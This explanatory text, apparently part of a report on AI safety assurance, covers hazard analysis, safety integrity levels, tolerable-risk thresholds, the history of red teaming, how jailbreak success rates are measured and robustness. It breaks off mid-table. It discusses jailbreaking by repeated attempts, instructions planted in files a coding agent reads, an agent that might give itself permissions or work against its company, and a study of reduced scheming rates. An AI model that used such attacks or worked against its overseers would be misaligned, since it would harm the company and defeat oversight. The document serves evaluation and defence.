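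Carlucci and colleagues went further in 2026 by studying the hazards of a coding agent that could change an AI company's own software. They used public documents to describe a generic company. One of the eight hazards they identified was a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities, which could arise if staff command the agent to stop only after it has done damage. The command might be late because the approval procedure is slow or the warning takes too long to reach someone who can act on it.

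Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method to look for gaps in what companies had published. The public documents named somebody who could expand an agent's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. They note that such a person may exist inside a company, and that other analysts working from the same documents would probably draw the control structure differently and find a different set of hazards. One completed analysis is therefore limited evidence that no hazards were missed.

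Mylius suggests that evaluators could use STPA, a hazard analysis method, to identify which limits on a model's capabilities matter. For example, if the rental company relies on the agent being unable to give itself new permissions, somebody should test whether it can. The result would then support or undermine a specific step in the argument about the database, and if the agent could give itself permissions, the company would know which protection it had lost.

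### Levels of protection and levels of capability

Engineers grade some protections by *safety integrity level*, or SIL. A hazard analysis shows how much a risk must be reduced, and the SIL states how reliable the protection must be to achieve this. The bands in the international standard IEC 61508 are as follows:

| Level | Chance of failure each time the protection is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for protection that works continuously |
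|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column suits safeguards that are needed only occasionally, such as an emergency valve or a block on the rental company's database that stops deletions when there is no recent backup. Without the block, the company expects to lose its records once every two years. If it will tolerate one such loss in a thousand years, the block may fail at most one in every 500 times it is needed, which is within the SIL 2 band.

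Feakins and colleagues describe Anthropic's *AI Safety Levels* and Google DeepMind's *Critical Capability Levels* as a potential analogue of SILs. Anthropic's policy during 2025 set a threshold at the ability to give people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached the threshold needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, which included stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It issued version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026.

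DeepMind defines a Critical Capability Level as a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. In its September 2025 framework, a model reaches one of these levels when it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. "Expected harm" combines likelihood with severity, so this wording refers to risk, though DeepMind attaches no number to it.

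A higher SIL means better protection, whereas a higher Critical Capability Level means a more dangerous model, because a SIL limits how often a protection may fail and a Critical Capability Level describes what a model can do. Anthropic's levels are harder to classify. Strictly speaking, they are names for sets of safeguards, which makes them more like SILs, but a separate capability threshold determines when each set is needed. Unlike meeting a SIL, putting the ASL-3 safeguards in place does not commit a company to a maximum failure rate, such as one harmful answer in every thousand dangerous requests.

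Some AI results include a failure rate. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that a training method had reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues describe this result as an implicit argument for risk reduction. A rate just under 1% would fall in the band for SIL 2, but the researchers measured how often a model misbehaved in situations they had designed, while a SIL concerns how often a protection fails when a hazard arises in use.

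SILs have critics among safety engineers. Khlaaf explains that because software fails systematically, its developers meet a SIL by using methods of construction and checking that are stricter for higher levels, rather than by measuring a failure rate. John McDermid, who co-wrote the work on upstream and downstream AI safety, questioned the evidence for this approach in a 2001 paper, *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* If nobody has shown that the stricter methods deliver the stated failure rates, then software developed to SIL 3 may not achieve the SIL 3 rate, however carefully it was built. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge these long-standing reservations but still think equivalent standards could help AI developers, who have few agreed measures.

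### Who decides what risk is tolerable

The rental company's safety integrity level (SIL) depended on its willingness to lose its records once in a thousand years. A hazard analysis can't supply that figure, because the acceptable rate is a judgement about how much risk people should accept.

British regulators use the principle that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The people responsible for a system must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The principle usually applies to risks between two limits. For members of the public, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is intolerable, and that a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

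ALARP can help developers decide how much extinction risk to accept only if somebody has first put a finite value on the loss or set a limit on its probability. If the severity of human extinction is infinite, even a tiny probability of it gives an infinite risk, and no company could ever release a model with any chance of causing it. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases this problem, since developers could stop once the cost of further reductions was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the severity is infinite, any reduction in probability has infinite value, so no finite cost would be disproportionate to it.

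Nuclear engineers make some of these decisions by choosing *design basis events*, the accidents a plant must withstand, such as a break in a large cooling pipe. They specify the size of the event and the limits within which the plant must stay. The specified size can be too small, as at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami of about 14 metres struck a plant whose owners had prepared for less than 6 metres. The severe scenarios in company safety frameworks serve a similar purpose, and Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint about unexplained worst cases applies equally to them. A company that shows its safeguards can handle one scenario has learned little about whether they can handle a worse one.

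Chauncey Starr was an American nuclear engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis. According to Khlaaf and West, he held that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave society to decide which ones to accept, through its institutions and in light of what the public values. Starr regarded experts taking over this decision as a sign of an autocratic society.

This is partly because people don't always judge harms by their total. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. The total is the same, but under what he called an individual value system the year-long disability is worse, because each further day is worse for that person than the one before. Measurement can't show whether a society should count harm this way.

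Starr proposed a limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. So he thought technologists could propose thresholds. The public could compare his number with familiar risks and reject it.

Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have taken over decisions that belong to society, and that they use talk of an arms race with China to justify weaker thresholds. The companies can reply that no government has given them a numerical threshold, and that someone has to decide whether to release a model in the meantime. California and the European Union require developers to assess severe risks, but Carlucci and colleagues note that neither has defined one of these risks, loss of control over AI, completely enough for consistent oversight.

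Established industries also leave some decisions to the company. Feakins and colleagues explain that a designated risk owner decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safety work. However, this person normally works within limits set by others. In American military programmes, an appointed authority must accept the known risks before anyone is exposed to them, and a representative of the users must agree if the risks are Serious or High. An AI company that writes its own thresholds and then decides whether it has met them has neither check, unless it arranges one voluntarily.

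### Unknown likelihoods and unlimited uses

AI developers have a stronger defence on likelihood. Khlaaf, who wants them to use engineering methods, concedes that it is hard to set a tolerable risk for AI because nobody can quantify its new kinds of failure as engineers do for control equipment. Carlucci and colleagues identify three obstacles to estimating the likelihood of losing control of an AI system. There is no agreed way to break the path to disaster into steps, no such catastrophe has happened, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are too immature to supply reliable numbers. They therefore declined to rate the hazards they had identified, because ratings based on public information would look more precise than they were.

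The likelihood of cyberattacks is easier to estimate, because security specialists have catalogued the steps attackers take and have decades of records. A company can likewise count how often its own agent issues a bad command. Where there is no frequency data, the military standard lets engineers use verbal levels such as Remote, so they can still rank hazards. Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the best method available for severe harms with no precedent.

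Capability thresholds are a reasonable response when nobody can estimate how likely a terrorist is to misuse a model, because a developer can at least test whether the model would help. But this avoids the need to estimate likelihoods only until the model has the capability. After that, the safety argument depends on how often people will try to get past the safeguards and how often the safeguards will fail.

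The other difficulty, which Bloomfield and Rushby raised, is that general-purpose models have no fixed use. Engineers of self-driving cars limit the problem by defining an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf proposes the same approach for AI, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Assessors would describe the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could come, the groups that anti-discrimination law protects, and the assets at stake. They would then look for hazards in combinations of these.

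One of Khlaaf's examples is software that classifies skin cancers. The hazard is that the training data represents some groups of patients badly. This becomes dangerous when a doctor uses the software on darker skin and the software mistakes a cancer for something harmless. Khlaaf rates the hazard Critical and Probable, which is a High risk on the military scale. The rating would make little sense for the underlying image model, which someone else might use to sort photographs of furniture.

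Assessing one use at a time, as Khlaaf insists, greatly reduces the number of combinations to consider. The suggested lists contain 17 areas of application, 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which make 2,261 combinations before an assessor considers who is using the system or how. Choosing one application leaves 133, many of which will be irrelevant to a particular product.

For the rental company, the domain might cover requests from trained staff to correct or merge up to 500 customer records, outside opening hours, with a recent backup in place. The agent would have to stop and hand over to a person if a request fell outside those limits. The company would have to repeat the analysis if it let the agent handle payments, even if the model and its test results stayed the same.

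## Red teaming

Red teamers try to make a system go wrong, which may expose problems that nobody imagined in a hazard analysis. Security engineers took the term from the military and changed its meaning to a staged attack on an organisation's defences. AI developers changed it again, and mostly use it for attempts to get harmful output from a model.

### From war games to computer networks

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), the US military was formally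 using the term "red team" by the 1960s. Kriegsspiel and the RAND simulations both tested how a plan might fare against an opponent who reacted to it.

In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US agency responsible for protecting classified computer systems, began sending red teams to assess those systems. These independent evaluators acted as attackers and identified weaknesses that needed fixing. During the 1990s groups called "tiger teams" did much the same work. Red teams were now testing computer systems in use, whereas the war games had tested plans.

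Military red teaming developed differently. After the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failures in Iraq, a US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge assumptions and argue against the favoured plan. Majumdar and colleagues regard such critical thinking as the original purpose of red teaming and complain that AI companies have lost that purpose by testing only what they have already built.

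Their own dates give this history limited support. The security agency's red teams came before the Fort Leavenworth courses, and the Prussian players were acting out an enemy, which is closer to what a security red team does. But the complaint is reasonable regardless of the history, because a team that starts work after a model exists can't usefully ask whether anyone should build it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to start with that question.

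### How a security engagement runs

The entry *red team* in the computer-security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes its definition from CNSSI 4009, a 2022 glossary for national security systems. A red team is a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attacks against an organisation's security. It aims to improve that security by demonstrating the effects of successful attacks and what works for the defenders, known as the blue team, "in an operational environment". The definition therefore requires a particular kind of adversary, a set of defenders and a working organisation.

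Suppose the car-rental company whose coding agent maintains its customer database hires such a team. Before the attack, the two sides agree *rules of engagement*. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) explains that these rules set the scope, the threat model, the legal protections and the red lines that prevent accidental losses. The company might let the team try to reach customer records at any hour, forbid it to alter them, and name a manager who can stop the exercise.

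The next stage is *adversary emulation*. Security specialists use reports of real attacks to describe an attacker's goals, resources and usual methods. The rental company's team might emulate criminals who steal customer data and demand a ransom. Such criminals take the easiest way in, so if they could get a password by deceiving somebody at a rental counter, a team emulating them would not spend three weeks on the language model.

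In the exploitation stage, the team looks for weaknesses and uses them. It might find the agent's access key in a shared folder and use it to read the records.

The test includes the blue team's response. Khlaaf says the purpose of a security exercise is to test realistically whether an organisation can detect and respond to a staged attack. In this invented case, an engineer notices after three hours that somebody is using the agent's key from an unfamiliar place, and revokes the key an hour later.

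The final step is reporting, which Sinha and colleagues treat as a joint duty. The red team demonstrates each weakness and argues fairly for its importance, and the host works out a remedy. If the flaw is in another company's product, the red team or the host must also tell that company, under an agreed procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

The rental company can conclude that its staff took four hours to shut out this type of attacker, who had read the records by then. It has learned nothing about whether the agent might delete those records by accident.

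### The move to language models

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, at first to find security flaws. Two papers from 2022 used the term for finding harmful output instead. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one model to test another. They had in mind Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company withdrew after users provoked it into sending racist tweets. They wanted to find such failures before the public did.

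Perez and colleagues had one model write questions, a chatbot answer them, and a classifier (here, a model trained to recognise offensive text) mark the offensive answers. When the question-writer produced half a million questions that one person might ask another, the chatbot answered offensively 3.7% of the time. They then trained the question-writer to provoke offensive answers, and one version succeeded more than 40% of the time with the same chatbot. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of that version's questions, which asked things like what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The higher rate therefore describes how the chatbot behaved on one narrow subject, not in the small talk that produced the 3.7% rate.

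Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, defined red teaming as probing a model adversarially for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. They recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to "behave badly" in conversation. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 to 4. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the results depend heavily on what those people thought of trying.

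Models trained on human feedback became harder to provoke into harmful replies as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but plain models did not. At every size, the hardest to provoke were models that generated 16 replies and offered only the least harmful, though they often avoided harm by being evasive rather than helpful.

Several parts of the security exercise are missing here. The crowdworkers were adversarial, but nobody asked them to act with the aims and resources of a particular fraudster or propagandist. There was also no blue team, which would have had to notice attacks as they happened. Researchers instead retrained the model after the attempts were over.

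The answers to the three questions from the beginning show how far the meaning had moved. A security red team tests an organisation, including its staff. The two sides specify the adversary, the scope and the rules beforehand, and a good result supports the claim that the defenders coped with that adversary on that occasion. Perez, Ganguli and their colleagues tested models. They specified beforehand how to produce the attempts and who or what would judge them, though Ganguli and colleagues left the standard of harm to each worker. According to Perez and colleagues, a clean result would have been evidence that the chatbot is at low risk of harmful behaviour on the kind of questions tested. A security manager who hears that a supplier has "red-teamed" its model might expect to learn how quickly somebody would notice an attack, but neither study measured that.

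### Official and current definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 made the broader meaning official for a time. The order mentioned red teaming eight times and defined AI red teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled setting and with the developers taking part. Dedicated teams would most often do the work, using adversarial methods to look for flaws such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

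The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the executive order's definition of red teaming was much wider than the usual security definition. It covered more than security, and it described adversarial methods only as the usual approach, so a test could qualify without them. A careful check of whether a chatbot gives the right opening hours could therefore count as red teaming. The order is no longer in force. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

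Current definitions remain broad, and the two given here are not legal definitions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes red teaming as adversarially probing generative AI systems to surface harms. A guide from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, calls it a "structured approach to identify vulnerabilities and mitigate risks across AI systems" (quoted in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber). The OWASP guide is closer to the security tradition because it covers the software and procedures around a model as well as the model itself.

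Researchers also call red teaming *algorithmic* when software does most of it. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists the three usual components as an attack model, a target model and a judge model. Perez and colleagues used this arrangement, which includes no defenders, in 2022.

NIST's glossary still defines "red team" in the security sense, so an official who looks up the term will find a description that fits few of the exercises AI companies report. This mismatch could matter in government reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that AI companies can volunteer for a review under Executive Order 14409, and that those who do may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results. Their answers will be of little use unless both the company and the government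 know which kind of exercise produced the results.

### What AI red teams have done

In a 2024 study, Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises. Companies ran five of them, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, Gopher and two versions of Claude. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Perez and colleagues ran the Gopher exercise, and Ganguli and colleagues ran the one on the earlier version of Claude.

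The six red-teaming exercises had no common aim. One focused on national security, while others looked for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some organisations ran a single round, and others used early results to decide what to test next. The testers were invited experts, crowdworkers, conference visitors or other language models. Crowdworkers and visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, but two of the companies mentioned six or seven months of testing before release. Testers short of time tended to stay with whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested.

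The exercises had no shared reporting standard. Only half led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one led to publication of the full set of attempts. Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues warn that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a show of protection.

The finding about release decisions is weaker than it looks, because Feffer and colleagues searched for cases in reports and news stories, where a model that a company quietly abandoned would be unlikely to appear. The companies may also have fixed the worst problems first, though they published too little for outsiders to judge. Feffer and colleagues recommend setting a threshold of acceptable risk beforehand. Without one, a company that finds problems has no agreed point at which it must hold the model back.

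Later public exercises were broader still. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes one run with NIST in 2024, in which 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel assistant make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Revealing a spoiler is a failure if the guide is meant to avoid them, but it is very different from a security breach. Kennedy and colleagues say that AI red teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation and seems to aim mainly at *coverage*, a view of all the harms a system might produce. Security teams usually have a narrower aim, which is to find the route a likely attacker would take.

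Covering every risk is hard. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* argues that current work favours risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have already caused public controversy.

Sinha and colleagues compared AI and security red teaming stage by stage, using an earlier review of 99 AI papers and 69 security papers. All of the AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, but none reported agreeing terms before the exercise, scanning for weaknesses, analysing them, or exploiting ordinary software. The security papers covered the stages better, but none reported an attack on an AI component.

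These figures describe what researchers publish, which may differ from what red teams do. Researchers describing a new attack on models have little reason to discuss contracts, and a company's team may agree strict rules of engagement without writing about them. Every paper on AI red teaming included an attack on some AI, which is unsurprising. Still, several stages appeared in none of the papers, which suggests that many researchers do not consider them part of the task. Sinha and Feffer worked on both this comparison and the 2024 study, so the two are not fully independent.

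Microsoft's practice is closer to a mixture. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than 80 operations the company's team had carried out by October 2024. For each operation, the team records the system under test, the person it is emulating, the methods, the weakness and the impact. The team tests whole products where it can, and has found that simple methods often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.

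One operation would have been familiar to any security engineer. A video-processing product used an outdated component, which could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources through a specially prepared file. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Testing only the AI model would have missed the weakness, which had nothing to do with the model.

Another operation had no attacker. The team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex, repeated each request 50 times, and labelled the results by hand to look for bias. Elsewhere, it posed as distressed users asking a chatbot for help. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when someone works to extract it. That is a sensible reason to test for accidents,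 and it means that "red teaming" no longer implies simulating an enemy.

Bullwinkel and colleagues separate red teaming from *benchmarking*, which means scoring models on a fixed set of tests. Benchmarks make comparison easy but measure known kinds of harm, whereas a red team can discover new ones. They report their own company's experience and don't compare their approach with another on the same products. Even so, the paper shows that one team can do both kinds of work if it records whom it is emulating each time.

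### Attack success rate

Many AI researchers summarise red teaming results as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful. People use this rate to claim that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence often does not support such claims.

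Their main example is *jailbreaking*, getting a model to comply with a request that it is supposed to refuse. They begin by asking what the rate is an estimate of, and their answer is a threat model with three parts:

- *Success criteria* state exactly which responses would count as undesirable for a given request.
- A *goal distribution* describes the harmful requests that matter and how common each is. The requests in a test are a sample from it.
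- *Conditions* cover everything else about the attack, such as the attacker's resources, knowledge and access to the model.

These, together with a rule for adding up the results, define a true probability that an attack succeeds. The published rate estimates that probability, just as a survival rate in a medical trial estimates survival for future patients. Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreaking studies quite often make comparisons as invalid as comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

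Attack success rates usually differ because of the number of tries allowed. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. The attack success rate normally measures the share of goals an attacker reaches, not the share of tries that succeed, and researchers can count a goal as reached if any one of several tries succeeds.

Suppose the rental company tests two models with 100 requests for customers' private details, all of which they should refuse. Model A has a 2% chance of complying with any of the requests each time. Model B always complies with two of the requests and never with the other 98. The chance that Model A complies at least once in *k* tries is 1 − 0.98^*k*, which gives these expected rates:

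| Tries counted for each request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 2% |

Model A's rate rises from 2% to 64% although the model has not changed. A supplier could make Model A look much safer than an identical competing product by reporting the single-try rate for Model A and the best-of-50 rate for the competitor. Models A and B also have the same single-try rate but need different remedies. The company could block Model B's two bad requests, whereas Model A might comply with anything if someone asks often enough.

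All the figures in the table are correct. The best-of-50 rate matters if an attacker can repeat a request 50 times unnoticed, and the single-try rate matters if the company suspends an account after one such request. The company needs the rate for each try to estimate how many accidents ordinary work will cause, as in the earlier calculation for destructive commands.

Making more attempts at each request can greatly raise a jailbreaking method's reported success rate. Huang and colleagues tested two methods on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and selected the most promising, but generated only one with the other method. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance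 of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

Huang and colleagues varied the settings that control how a model picks its words and concluded that some settings made it more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of that work with the same 100 requests. The success rate for a single try stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, because many requests that had almost no chance of success now had a small chance on each try, which made at least one success likely over 49 tries.

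Chouldechova and colleagues then tried using no jailbreak at all. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 jailbreaking methods, counting about 50 tries for each, and reported a success rate of 88% for the best of them against one Llama 2 model. They had also reported 31% for a single try of their 160 plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each of those requests 50 times, at a very random setting, and got a best-of-50 rate of 83%. The random setting explains part of the rise, and the two groups used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But most of the other jailbreaking methods had scored below 60%, so any new method ought to beat simple repetition.

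### Judges, requests and instructions

Even with the same number of tries, two rates may not be comparable. The judge is often another language model, and it makes mistakes. If the true success rate is *α*, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × *α* + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models. The problem can be worse for a fairly safe model. If the true rate is 1%, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of real successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or nearly 6%, so most of the measured successes are false alarms.

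Some of the requests may be harmless too. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities, which they thought OpenAI's rules prohibited. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category, they found that complying with only one would clearly break the rules. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable, so a high success rate on such requests is little evidence about a model's safety.

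The instructions given to testers also affect how often attacks succeed. In 2026, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways the instructions varied, including their length and whether they defined harm. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to produce 45 versions, had one model turn each version into attacks, and tried the attacks on five models, including the attacking model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%).

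Feffer and colleagues did not vary the examples and definitions separately from the original instructions they came with, so something else about those texts may explain the differences. They also report that changing the type of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, at 1.31. This is not very surprising, since a model may well guard against some harms better than others. But they are right that a success rate can't be interpreted without knowing the instructions behind it. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the instructions help determine the goals and the conditions.

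These criticisms apply to rates and comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof", where one successful attack shows that a failure is possible. If a tester gets the rental company's agent to reveal a single customer's card number, the company has a problem to fix, however many tries it took. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that none is possible.

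### Stress testing or a branch of security

In 2023 Khlaaf argued that "red teaming" is the wrong name for the language-model practice, because it explores harm that a model might do, which is a matter of safety, and does not measure how ready anyone is to resist an attack. Khlaaf thinks researchers such as Perez and Ganguli probably had in mind *boundary* or *stress testing*, in which engineers try extreme or unusual inputs to find unknown ways a system can fail.

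This describes the 2022 papers well. Having a model answer half a million questions while a classifier counts the offensive replies is much more like a stress test than a simulated break-in. But Khlaaf classes stress testing as a form of verification, which needs a specification to check against, and Ganguli and colleagues deliberately did not specify what counted as harm. Their exercise was partly meant to find out what people would object to, so "exploratory testing" might be a more accurate name.

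Sinha and colleagues take the opposite position, that AI red teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of security red teaming. They argue that attackers look for the weakest point, whether it is in the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one is not emulating a real attacker. Security red teams adapted to the internet and cloud computing, and could adapt again. AI specialists would bring knowledge of failures that nobody can simply patch, and security specialists would bring rules of engagement, realistic simulation of adversaries and disclosure practices.

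Sinha and colleagues' claim that AI red teaming descends from security red teaming is doubtful as history. They report that the two communities work mostly apart, with separate researchers and conferences, and the AI papers they counted lacked most of the stages that AI red teaming should have inherited. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* traces the practice to both software testing and security. The claim is much stronger as a recommendation that AI red teaming should follow security practice. Sinha and colleagues agree with Khlaaf on the facts more than their title suggests, because they too find that AI red teams seldom emulate a realistic adversary. But Khlaaf would rename the practice and place it within a wider safety assessment, while Sinha and colleagues would add the missing stages.

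Sinha and colleagues also consider the objection that AI differs in kind from ordinary software, so applying a security framework to it during a period of rapid change could impose the wrong structure. They reply that attackers don't distinguish between the two. This is a good answer when there is an attacker, but it doesn't cover Microsoft's distressed users, who have no hostile plan for a red team to emulate.

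The rental company should therefore choose a method based on what it is worried about. If an outsider might plant instructions in a file that the coding agent reads, the company needs a security exercise that includes the agent, its key and the staff who should notice the attack. If the agent might delete the storage volume after an ordinary request to merge accounts, the company needs a stress test with many realistic requests and a clear list of forbidden results.

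A third worry is that the agent might work against the company. Sinha and colleagues note that the software is then the adversary, and compare this with an insider threat, where the attacker is someone the organisation already trusts. A red team could emulate such an agent by taking over its account, with the same key and permissions, and trying to delete records unnoticed. The result would reflect the model's abilities only as well as the team imitated them, but it would show how long the staff took to revoke the key.

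## Robustness

Developers often call a model robust when red teamers have tried hard to make it misbehave and mostly failed. Engineers had long used the word for systems that keep working correctly under bad conditions. In machine learning, it usually means that some aspect of a model's behaviour, such as its answers, its accuracy or its refusal of certain requests, stays the same when its inputs change, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

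### Correct service under bad conditions

In engineering, robustness usually means the degree to which a system or component works correctly when it receives invalid inputs or its environment puts it under stress. *Robustness of software* (Ladkin, 2020) traces this definition back to at least 1990, when it appeared in an IEEE glossary. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, the vocabulary that Khlaaf follows, still used it. Because the definition refers to a degree, Ladkin thinks people should ask how robust a system is, since asking only whether it is robust means little.

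Ladkin's example is a hospital database of body temperatures. An entry of −30 is an invalid input. If a nurse measures 38°C but types 36, the entry is wrong but still valid, because a living patient could have that temperature. Validity also depends on the range the programmers choose, so a reading of 34 is invalid if they allow 35 to 38 but valid if they allow 33 to 40.

Avižienis and colleagues define robustness more broadly, as dependability despite external faults, which include users' mistakes, electrical interference and intruders as well as invalid inputs. The mistyped 36 is an external fault, so a database that required confirmation when a recorded fever suddenly disappeared would be more robust in this sense.

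Both definitions require a statement of what correct service is. When the Ariane 5 measuring unit shut down, it met its written specification but was not robust by the standard of what the rocket needed.

In an English court case in 2019, sub-postmasters, who ran local post offices, disputed accounts produced by the Post Office's Horizon software. Courts had already convicted some of them of crimes. The Post Office's barrister argued that Horizon was robust, meaning that it worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and that controls kept the risk of lasting errors very small. Ladkin objects that engineers use the word for how software handles invalid input, which was not among the listed issues in the case. Software can reject every invalid entry and still process valid ones wrongly. The barrister's claim was closer to one about reliability, and Ladkin argues that a court should expect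 observed failure rates and details of the system's design to support such a claim. The court found it possible that Horizon had completed some transactions incorrectly and shown others that never took place.

### Stability around an input

The 2019 survey *Machine Learning Testing* quotes the IEEE definition and then adapts it. It measures robustness as the difference between a system's correctness before and after something disturbs its data, its learning program or its software framework. Correctness is still part of the definition, but robustness now depends on how much of it the system loses. For a system that is right 60% of the time both before and after the disturbance, the difference is zero.

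Much of this research deals with *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets them wrong. A model *h* is locally stable at an input *x* if it gives the same label to every input *x′* within a small distance ε:

*h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε

The subscript *p* shows how to measure the distance. With *p* = 0, the distance is the number of pixels that differ; with *p* = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance; and with *p* = ∞, it is the largest change to any one pixel.

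The true label does not appear in that formula. It does appear in *robust accuracy*, which for *n* test examples with true labels *y*₁ to *yₙ* is

(1/*n*) × the number of examples *i* for which *h*(*x′*) = *yᵢ* for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *xᵢ*‖ₚ ≤ ε

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model is right about both the original input and everything within a set distance of it. Researchers can estimate it by attacking the model, but the estimate may be too high because they may miss an attack that works. They can also try to prove that no attack within that distance succeeds.

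To see how far the two formulas can differ, suppose the car-rental company uses a very simple classifier to find damage in photographs of returned cars. Software reduces each photograph to two numbers between 0 and 1, *a* for scratch-like lines and *b* for bare metal. The classifier then computes

score = 3*a* + *b* − 2

and labels the car damaged if the score is above zero. If *a* and *b* can each change by up to 0.1, the score can change by at most 3 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. A photograph whose score is more than 0.4 away from zero is therefore certain to keep its label, and this short proof is a *certificate* of stability.

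One photograph shows a scraped door in deep shade, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.4. The score is −1, so the classifier labels the car undamaged, which is wrong. Every photograph within the permitted distance scores between −1.4 and −0.6. The certificate therefore guarantees that the classifier will go on missing the scrape. The scraped door is the third of four test photographs:

| Photograph | True state | Score | Label | Certified stable | Counts towards robust accuracy |
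|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damaged | 0.9 | Damaged | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Undamaged | −1.2 | Undamaged | Yes | Yes |
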